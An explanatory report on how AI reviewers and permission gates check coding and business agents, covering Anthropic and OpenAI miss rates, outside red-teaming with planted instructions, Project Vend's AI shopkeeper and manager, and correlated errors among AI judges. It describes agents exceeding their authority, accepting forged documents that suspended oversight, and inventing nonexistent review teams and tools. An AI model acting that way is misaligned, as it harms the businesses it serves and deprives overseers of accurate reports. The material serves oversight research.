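In August, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. It then looked for actions that the user had not explicitly asked for and that scored 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a working database. These appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

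The comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who work on important systems may prefer to approve commands themselves, and mistakes in their sessions would do more damage regardless of who reviewed them. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean about 6 harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 7 per 100,000 with auto mode.

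### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the British AI safety company inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo told Anthropic which attacks had worked, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again. According to Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That total includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making its changes. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, auto mode caught about half of those it used to miss and missed about 2% of those it used to catch, so the improvement was not just memorisation. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted, and neither percentage is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. Apollo plans to run such campaigns for other developers, which gives it a reason to show that they help.

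Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against instructions that outsiders had planted in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts against three Claude models with auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review did. But even without a reviewer, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Nearly all of the protection came from the models doing the tasks, so the test shows very little about auto mode.

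Without Auto-review and the sandbox, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the two together stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, which may do better. Willison, who had predicted a disaster from attacks of this kind in 2026, said he wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem.

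### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

OpenAI reported in April 2026 that the reviewer had approved 99.1% of the requests it received in a sample of employees' sessions from March. It also reported that Codex stopped to ask a person for approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

Real traffic contains few harmful actions, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure how often an AI reviewer misses them. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user asked, such as by permanently deleting something. It refused 99.3% of actions that followed instructions planted by an outsider.

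The 99.3% covers only three kinds of attack: running an outsider's code, leaking secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included every kind they tested, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data, the figure dropped to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because the harm was not serious enough, and that their own researchers often agreed. They may be right, but the catch rate then depends partly on what the tester counts as harmful. A café that counted every wasted $30 order as a harm would measure a lower catch rate than one that counted only fraud.

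OpenAI warns that the system does not guarantee security. In some cases, its human and automated testers were able to mislead the reviewer into approving a command without the user's consent. OpenAI's catch rates all exclude harm that never reaches the reviewer, such as harm an agent does inside the sandbox.

### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

If a company's agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, a reviewer with the error rates Anthropic published in March would miss 17% of the harmful actions, or about 2, and catch the other 8. It would also block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. Only about one in six of its blocks would be correct, even though it would classify 99.6% of all actions correctly.

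The result depends heavily on how common harm is.

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The number of false blocks barely changes from row to row, because nearly all the actions in every row are harmless. If a company improved its planner until harmful actions became ten times rarer, 98% of its reviewer's blocks would be false, and the reviewer would appear to have got worse even though it had not changed.

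Whether catching 8 harmful actions is worth 40 false blocks depends on the costs. The reviewer saves money overall when the loss from a harmful action is more than about 4.8 times the cost of a false block (40 false blocks divided by 8.3 caught harms). For the espresso machine, the loss is 40 times the cost of a false block, so the reviewer is well worth having. For the $40 refund, the loss is only four times that cost, and the café would do slightly better to let refunds through and check them later.

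This reviewer approves 99.5% of actions. A program that blocked 48 actions at random would approve the same share, but it would catch one of the 10 harmful actions only about once in every 20 runs. If the agents did nothing harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 100% of actions, and so would a reviewer that approved everything without reading it. A high approval rate is therefore not evidence of either negligence or safety.

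Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests, about six times the share that this reviewer blocks, yet in Anthropic's test people caught about a sixth of the share of harmful actions assumed here. Users presumably reject many requests for reasons other than danger. Whether OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate is too high depends on how many of the approved requests were harmful, which the rate doesn't measure.

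### When nobody has stated the limits

Independent researchers have found far higher miss rates than the companies have. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. Claude made 253 changes, and 81.0% of the harmful ones went through. More than a third of the changes never reached the reviewer, because auto mode lets Claude edit files inside a project without review. Among the 160 that did, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

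Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous and ordinary work contains a different mix of tasks. But the result raises the question of whether the reviewer judged badly or lacked information about the rules.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of three products. One task asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. When the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, the reviewer allowed it. In all, the agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted limits, and 132 of them broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent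 had looked up.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Misses, limits unstated | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, limits unstated | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

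Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because making a reviewer stricter or more lenient normally reduces one and increases the other. Without the added sentence, none of the three reviewers was measurably more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one, and a careful person given the same request would also have had to guess.

Using a more capable model as the reviewer did not help. When the limits were not stated, Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's reviewer went from 10 misses in 24 to 1 when Yang and colleagues switched it to Claude Opus 5.5, but the drop came from a malfunction. Opus refused to answer at the reviewer's second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

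Some misses remained even when the limits were stated. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. It gave 30 forbidden actions a low rating for authorisation and a medium one for risk, but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. If a café wants its reviewer to stop every purchase from an unlisted supplier, however small, it has to state in the policy that low risk doesn't make up for missing permission.

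The added sentence helped the working agents more than it helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated in the request, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Telling Mona that the café has no stove would have helped more than having a reviewer check the egg order.

Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the limits from the answer key, so the limits were more complete and correct than most owners could write. Their figures for stated limits are therefore close to the best that these reviewers can do.

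### Refunds, credit files and trades

Tests on business decisions are recent and vary even more than the tests on code. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 130 requests for refunds, insurance payments, bank services and university exceptions. Every request clearly had to be denied under the written rules because the records lacked a required item. When the customer's note was neutral, the reviewers wrongly approved between 0% and 14.4% of requests, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. Two people who judged a sample of 53 cases, some of which deserved approval, gave the intended answer every time. They didn't have a queue of other cases to get through, which may be why they did much better than Anthropic's testers.

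AI reviewers differed widely in how well they resisted customers who tried to deceive them. In the most damaging test, the rate of wrong approvals ranged from 0% for GPT-6.1-Sol to 98% for Seed-2.0-Mini, a small model. GPT-6.1-Sol made no wrong approvals in any test, but it had helped select the cases, which may have favoured it. A café that chose its reviewer by price could end up with one that approves almost any refund a dishonest customer requests, so it should test the exact model it plans to use.

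Paperwork checks look more promising. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, had models check 300 synthetic credit memos against six requirements, such as whether the memo states the applicant's income consistently. Claude Sonnet 5.5, working alone, caught all 434 defects in which one statement contradicted another. Liu also split the six requirements among three copies of the same model. With three weaker models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects that came with a plausible explanation, but it raised more false alarms and used more than twice as much text. With Sonnet 5.5, the team caught two fewer defects and raised 15 more false alarms. Splitting up a review mostly trades missed defects for false alarms, so it suits decisions where a missed harm is much worse than a false block. These results may not carry over to fraud, because Liu's memos contained every fact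 needed to find the defect, and a fraudulent invoice can be internally consistent.

A miss rate averaged over all rules can also hide a rule that the reviewer hardly enforces. *ReguSim* (2026) tested four AI monitors on rules for financial trading. The monitors never accepted a case that broke the ban on reselling shares too soon, and they accepted at most 10.3% of cases that broke a limit on borrowing. In another category, labelled "insufficient", they accepted between 0% and 79.3% of cases, depending on the model and the test conditions.

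Harmful actions may also be much more common in financial work than the 10 in 10,000 assumed above. *Bank-World* (2026) tested four models on banking tasks in which certain payments needed approval for an exact amount. Of the attempts that reached payment, Gemini made unapproved or incorrect payments in 17 of 64, GPT's Sol model in 13 of 63, Claude Opus in 11 of 61, and Grok in none of 67. In another task, Opus paid two suppliers the full balance instead of the authorised instalment in five of eight attempts, overpaying by $21,320 each time. The tasks were deliberately hard, so these are not everyday rates. A gate that compares the payment with the approval would stop most such errors without a model's judgement.

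### People deciding about purchases and documents

People do better than 13.6% when they face fewer decisions and can see more of the evidence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 of an agent's requests involving procurement, email and shared documents. Half of the requests broke an instruction the user had given earlier. In one, the user had said that an auditor should receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file built from the full invoices.

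Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. Those who also saw the original instruction and a log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%. Those who saw the same facts combined into a statement of what the action would do approved 24.2%, though the difference between the last two approval rates could be chance. The fuller displays increased the time per decision from 16 seconds to more than 30, and reduced approvals of good requests from 91.7% to about 86%.

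These people caught between 45% and 76% of the forbidden requests, but they had only 12 requests to judge, and half were forbidden. An owner who sees one bad payment in a thousand has much less reason to stay alert. The café should therefore show its owner the invoice, the original request and the consequence of the payment, and ask for her approval rarely enough that she reads them.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a program that tracks where each document came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and letting it block actions cut one agent's rate of harmful outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0%.

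An AI reviewer that escalates an action relies on a person to judge it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

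People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. Another group decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer escalated. The reviewer escalated all seven, but the people blocked only 53.9% of them. A third group set standing rules in advance and did worst. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far.

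Some of those approvals were reasonable. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had requested it. But among people who had the reviewer's help, half also approved unrequested travel insurance, and 39% approved the lounge pass. If the reviewer had blocked the actions it escalated, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, along with 3 of the 11 that the task required. Blocking an unrequested $25 purchase is better than spending $15 of the owner's time asking about it, since she will often say yes.

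## What happened when an AI manager approved an AI shopkeeper's decisions

Project Vend is probably the best-documented case of one AI agent approving another's decisions in a real business. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first a single agent ran it, and later an AI manager had to approve that agent's financial decisions. In most weeks the shop no longer lost money. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, and people had to stop the worst deals.

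### One agent with nobody checking its prices

The first shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, which are heavy and expensive novelties, Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost. It sold many metal cubes at a loss, which caused the steepest drop in the shop's net worth. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15.

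Claudius gave discount codes to almost anyone who pressed for one. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed with the point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could recognise the mistake when someone pointed it out, but it didn't apply the lesson to later sales. This suggested that a second agent might help by asking the right question before each sale.

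### The manager, the designer and the person who paid

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Its new manager was the shop's chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Claudius could look up products in a web browser but could not pay for them, so a person had to check each purchase.

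Unlike the reviewers built into Codex and Claude Code, which only judge actions, Seymour also set strategy and urged Claudius to sell more. The revenue target was $15,000 for the quarter, so turning down a sale could hurt Seymour's own results. Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation, so the experiment tested an AI manager backed by few fixed rules in code.

The manager's arithmetic also needed checking. One of Seymour's messages put revenue so far at $2,649.20 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, but the gap was $12,350.80. The $64 error hardly matters, but a company should use ordinary code for calculations like this.

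### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than one hundred. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

A refund or credit usually costs a shop more than a discount. Suppose an item sells for $10, a discount takes off $2, and a refund or credit gives up the full $10. The table applies Anthropic's reported changes to invented starting numbers.

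| Concession | Before the manager | After the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts, $2 each | 100, costing $200 | 20, costing $40 |
| Free items, $10 each | 10, costing $100 | 5, costing $50 |
| Refunds, $10 each | 10, costing $100 | 30, costing $300 |
| Store credits, $10 each | 10, costing $100 | 20, costing $200 |
| Total | 130, costing $500 | 75, costing $590 |

In this example the shop makes 42% fewer concessions but gives away 18% more money. But if the shop had started with only two refunds and two credits, the total would have fallen from $340 to $190. Anthropic published the changes but not the counts, so the real total could have risen or fallen. Some of the refunds may also have been for orders that never arrived, and a good manager would approve those.

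Still, the pattern shows how a target can move losses from sales to refunds instead of reducing them. One of Seymour's sample targets was to make no transactions at a loss. A $10 sale at full price meets that target even if the shop refunds the $10 the next day. A better target would count revenue after discounts, gifts, refunds and credits. A gate could also limit the total that any one customer receives in a month.

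The approval rate alone doesn't show that Seymour was too lenient, for the same reason that OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate doesn't. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, gives a more informative account in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview. He says that Seymour started out strict about profit margins but would agree to an exception when Claudius explained that a particular customer was in a difficult situation. After enough messages, the two usually reached the same view.

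The problem at this stage was that Claudius could persuade its manager, not that it disobeyed. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers a business with two operating agents and a chief executive agent, and found no case in months of work where an operating agent tried to overrule or get around the chief executive. A reviewer that sees a fixed form and returns one verdict gives the planner fewer chances to persuade it than an open-ended chat does.

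The two agents also chatted when there was nothing to approve. Anthropic staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Stricter instructions eventually reduced these conversations.

Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour. Seymour approved far more requests for leniency than it refused, and it replaced discounts with concessions that gave up the whole price. It also ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, a problem that extends well beyond this shop.

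### An onion contract and a job offer

One employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The employee would buy the onions directly from a supplier. If the price had risen by January, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if it had fallen, the employee would pay the shop. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

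The most reliable way to catch this contract would have been a list of the kinds of deal the shop may make, with anything else going to a person. The list would include selling a snack for immediate payment but not betting on January's onion price. A reviewer assigned to check legality might also have caught the contract, though Seymour seems to have considered only whether the deal was a good opportunity. A spending limit would not have caught it, because the shop paid nothing up front and $260 is a modest sum.

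The onion contract was also a bad deal. Seymour had told Claudius never to price anything below a 50% margin, which means charging at least twice what an item costs. The suppliers' prices ran from $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and Seymour chose $0.65 because it was the middle of that range, which left no margin. A gate that enforced Seymour's pricing rule would have stopped the contract, even without a check against onion law.

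Claudius made the other illegal offer by itself. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius offered the employee a job as the shop's security officer at $10 an hour. Claudius did not say that the job would need the chief executive's approval until another employee explained that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum.

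The approval rule failed here because Claudius made the job offer before asking Seymour. A check on payments wouldn't have helped, since Claudius could make the offer just by sending a chat message. The shop needed a check on outgoing messages that commit it to something, such as a job, a price or a delivery date. A model could pick out those messages, and code could hold them until someone with the right authority approved them. Job offers should need a person's approval.

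Andon Labs had a check of this kind for one agent's emails. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked the agent for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. A person reviewed the email, and it was never sent.

### Who really has authority

Before Seymour started work, Anthropic let Claudius run a vote on the new manager's name. One employee told Claudius that everyone in their part of the company had voted for a particular name, and Claudius believed it without evidence. Claudius then confused choosing a name with choosing a manager and announced that a human employee had won the post meant for Seymour. According to Anthropic, the people overseeing the project had to take back control. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other co-founder, recalls that the human chief executive resigned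 the next day.

Code that counted one vote per Slack account would have prevented the false total. But even an accurate count should not have let Claudius replace its own manager, because that changes who approves its decisions, and no agent should be able to change oversight rules.

Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* were more determined testers. Anthropic lent the newspaper a vending machine and let them test the setups from both phases. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, ran the trial, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the trial lasted three weeks, and the AI shopkeeper started with $1,000 and was free to make single purchases of up to $80.

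Reporters persuaded Claudius to give away its stock. According to Beam AI, a company that sells AI agents, one reporter convinced Claudius that it was a communist vending machine meant to serve the workers, and prices fell to zero. The $80 limit didn't prevent this because it applied to what Claudius paid for goods, not what it charged. A minimum price set in code and based on each item's cost would have prevented most of the giveaways.

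Adding Seymour did not solve the problem. The reporters forged documents in which a board of directors suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions. The agents accepted the documents, and the goods became free again. Futurism reports that the team ended the experiment after three weeks.

Careful reading could not have reliably exposed the forgery, since false board minutes can look just like real ones. The shop should have treated the document as a claim and checked it with the principal through a channel set up in advance, such as a known phone number or an account that only the principal can use. It should have left Seymour's powers as they were until the principal confirmed the change. A day's delay would have done the shop very little harm, because a real board decision to make snacks free could have waited that long.

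In another case, at one of Andon Labs' office vending machines, people created a Slack profile that looked identical to an Andon Labs employee's and convinced the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only users' display names, so it couldn't tell the two accounts apart. Nobody lost money, because a person still had to complete each purchase. Giving the agent each user's unique account number would have exposed the fake account.

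Checking a person's identity doesn't establish their authority. The employee who won Claudius's election was who he appeared to be, but he had no right to the post. A company therefore needs one record of which account belongs to whom and another of what each person may approve. Code can check both records before an instruction changes a price or an approval right, and a model can help by noticing when a message claims authority.

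Agents also made false claims about controls. When Petersson asked one agent who made sure its prices were fair, it said that at least two members of a four-person pricing team reviewed every change. The team didn't exist, and the agent invented names when Petersson asked for them. This agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Another agent, on the more capable GPT-5, described a tool that filled an online shopping cart and then waited for a person to approve the order. That tool didn't exist either, and the agent kept defending the story after Backlund challenged it. An owner who wants to know whether a decision was reviewed should check the ledger rather than ask the agent.

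### Lost sales and large promises

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. Besides the checks by Seymour and the person who paid, Andon Labs staff read almost every customer conversation, and oversight agents read the rest of the output and reported anything clearly harmful.

To save money, Andon Labs showed the oversight agents only short, overlapping stretches of each agent's messages. The oversight agents often couldn't tell whether an agent was telling the truth, because the evidence lay outside the stretch they were reading. Andon Labs therefore also gave longer records to a reasoning model from time to time, after the events, but neither check could block anything.

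The most expensive promises came from a "Happy Hour" that one agent invented, with everything on sale for $1. The agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price, and it sold a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000. It estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40 in sales. After someone questioned whether the business could afford this, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

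All of these sales would have failed a simple check of price against cost. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal also helped, at least for a while. An automatic reminder before each large promise would be easy to add, but it would still depend on the agent's judgement, so the price check in code should come first.

In the business with a chief executive agent, people at Andon Labs handled refunds by hand. Once, when they hadn't answered for about half an hour, the agent declared a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its records with pointless notes and tasks. It made no unauthorised payment, so the requirement for human approval worked. But an agent waiting for approval needs useful work, such as telling customers when to expect an answer.

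### What helped the shop

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making Claudius follow a procedure. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with an optimistic guess. Later, it had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic.

Better information also helped. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item in stock, so it no longer had to remember the cost while bargaining. It could also send payment links and collect the money before ordering, which reduced the risk that a customer would request something expensive and never pay for it.

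Clothius was a more successful addition than Seymour. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate, with Clothius handling merchandise while Claudius concentrated on food and drinks. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. Clothius did not approve Claudius's decisions, so this was a division of labour rather than a separation of duties. The result suggests that a company with one overloaded agent may gain more from giving some of that agent's work to another agent than from adding a manager.

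No one can say how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the second phase, and Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases. The shop also expanded to New York and London, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes. Anthropic's employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which by itself would have reduced discounts under any manager.

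A fair test of Seymour would have switched the manager on and off in alternate weeks and kept everything else the same. In Fortune (2026), Petersson recommends building a shadow copy of the company, which an AI runs in parallel to show where it fails. This could work for a company that already has human managers. A café could copy just the manager's job. The AI would give a verdict on each request but couldn't enforce it, and the owner could compare a month of those verdicts with her own before letting it block anything.

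### Newer models and a manager that buys things

In the June 2026 *Latent Space* interview, Backlund said Claudius and Seymour were working together better on the latest Sonnet model. Claudius was less likely to quote prices that were too low, so it had less need of a strict manager. Seymour had moved on to new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, while Claudius handled daily requests.

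This may be a better use of two agents, but it leaves a gap in oversight. An agent that plans a mystery box and buys its contents is both planner and executor, and Claudius is in no position to refuse its manager. If Seymour keeps its approval powers, another party should approve Seymour's own projects.

By then the agents could also buy from Amazon themselves, and one purchase showed the weakness of giving orders by chat. Seymour told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would handle it. Claudius had already started the checkout, didn't see the message in time and completed the order. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders. A gate that checked for a current approval just before payment would have stopped the purchase even if Claudius hadn't read the message.

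Backlund says that Andon Labs has explored such arrangements too little to offer general rules. Its main public test, Vending-Bench 2, measures how well an agent runs a business, not how well it approves another agent's decisions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that one agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, dealing with difficult suppliers and other disruptions, and that each model's score is an average of five runs. The test can compare models under equal conditions, which the office shop could not.

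Luna, the AI manager at Andon Market, was later lenient with an employee much as Seymour had been with customers. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna gave the worker warnings and extra training for months, without taking any contractual action, before the dismissal. Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

Luna's switch from a warning to dismissal is harder to interpret. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that an Andon Labs employee told Luna about the earlier warnings and prompted it further before it agreed to the dismissal. The new facts may have justified the change, but Luna may also have been inclined to agree with the person asking. If the café's owner wants an independent opinion on a dismissal, she should give the AI manager the full attendance record and ask for its opinion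 before sharing her own.

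## Why a reviewer can share the errors of the agents it checks

A reviewer is useful only if it catches mistakes that the first agent makes or overlooks. Claudius and its manager ran on the same model, so the manager was less likely to catch Claudius's mistakes. Using a different model for the manager would have helped somewhat, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

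### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose an AI reviewer approves 95% of good proposals and 15% of bad ones, and the café adds a second reviewer with the same approval rates. The café can require both to approve a proposal, or let it go ahead if either approves. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
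| One reviewer | 95% | 15% |
| Both must approve | 90.25% | 2.25% |
| Either can approve | 99.75% | 27.75% |

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of approving projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They called an organisation a hierarchy if a project needs approval at every level, and a polyarchy if any of several units can approve it alone. A hierarchy rejects more good projects but accepts fewer bad ones, so the better choice depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm each kind of error does.

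For the café's $12,000 payment, where a false block costs $300, requiring a second approval reduces losses if more than about 0.9% of such payments are harmful. For a $40 refund, where a false block costs $10, it reduces losses only if more than about 8.5% are harmful. These percentages don't include the cost of running the second model.

Reviewers' mistakes are rarely unrelated, however. If each reviewer misses a bad proposal with probability m, and their misses have correlation r, both miss it with probability

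m² + r·m(1 − m)

Here r is 0 if the reviewers' misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same proposals. If each reviewer misses 15% of bad proposals (m = 15%) and r is 0.5, both miss 8.6% of them, compared with 2.25% if their misses were unrelated. A bad proposal that gets past one reviewer then has a 57.5% chance of getting past the other. The second reviewer prevents half as many misses as an independent one would. In general, correlation reduces the second reviewer's benefit by the fraction r.

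The same formula applies to a planner and its reviewer. Suppose each would get 10% of decisions wrong on its own. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would catch 90% of the planner's errors, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would catch only 45%. A reviewer's catch rate on another agent's errors can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will check its own company's planner.

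### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

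Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. Errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies. Fit is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these shared errors may have been reasonable views that the researchers didn't hold. Still, a café that asked a second model to reconsider rejected job applicants should expect it to repeat many of the first model's judgements.

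Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. By a standard formula, n judges with an average error correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges found a contradiction that wasn't there.

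*SynthAVE* (2026) gives a similar figure for a business task, labelling products for online shops. Its panel had 21 judges, but many used the same model family with different prompts, and together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Error correlation averaged 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel still did better than its best single judge. But a café that had one model review decisions as accountant, lawyer and buyer would gain much less than it would from three independent reviewers.

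No way of combining a panel's verdicts can produce the right answer if every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models from 21 provider families and found that correlations between pairs of models understate how often a whole group fails at once. The formula for effective votes may therefore make large panels look safer than they are. Failures of a whole group were rare in the tests, so the exact size of the understatement is uncertain.

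### Reviewers that favour similar work

An AI judge that shares a false belief with another model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct, even if it has no preference for the model. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the same company. The judges underestimated stronger models, because a judge can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A café with an excellent planner and a mediocre reviewer should therefore expect the reviewer to block good plans as well as miss harmful ones.

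In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine AI judges grade other models' written answers without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models by how much their mistakes overlapped beyond the chance overlap expected from their accuracy. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, and the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

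Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. The models in both 2025 studies are now old, and a correlation between judges' scores and similarity doesn't prove that one causes the other. But the measurements from 2026 also show substantial correlation, so the problem persists in newer models.

Many AI agents' work is already reviewed by the same product that produced it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 proposed code changes in public projects between January 2024 and April 2026 that an AI agent had written and an AI reviewer had examined. In about 84% of them, at least one review came from the same product as the code. The share was 96% for changes written by Microsoft's Copilot and below 1% for those written by Claude Code.

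These figures don't show that products are more lenient with their own work. Three of the four reviewers that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on changes from their own product. But those changes may have been larger or of a different kind, and nobody checked whether the comments were right. Knowing which product wrote a change and which reviewed it also doesn't establish whether they share a model, because two products may use the same model and one product may use several. The study measured how often products review their own changes, but not how many errors those reviews miss.

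### Groups of agents under one organisation

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls them all. The paper comes from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and its main point is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

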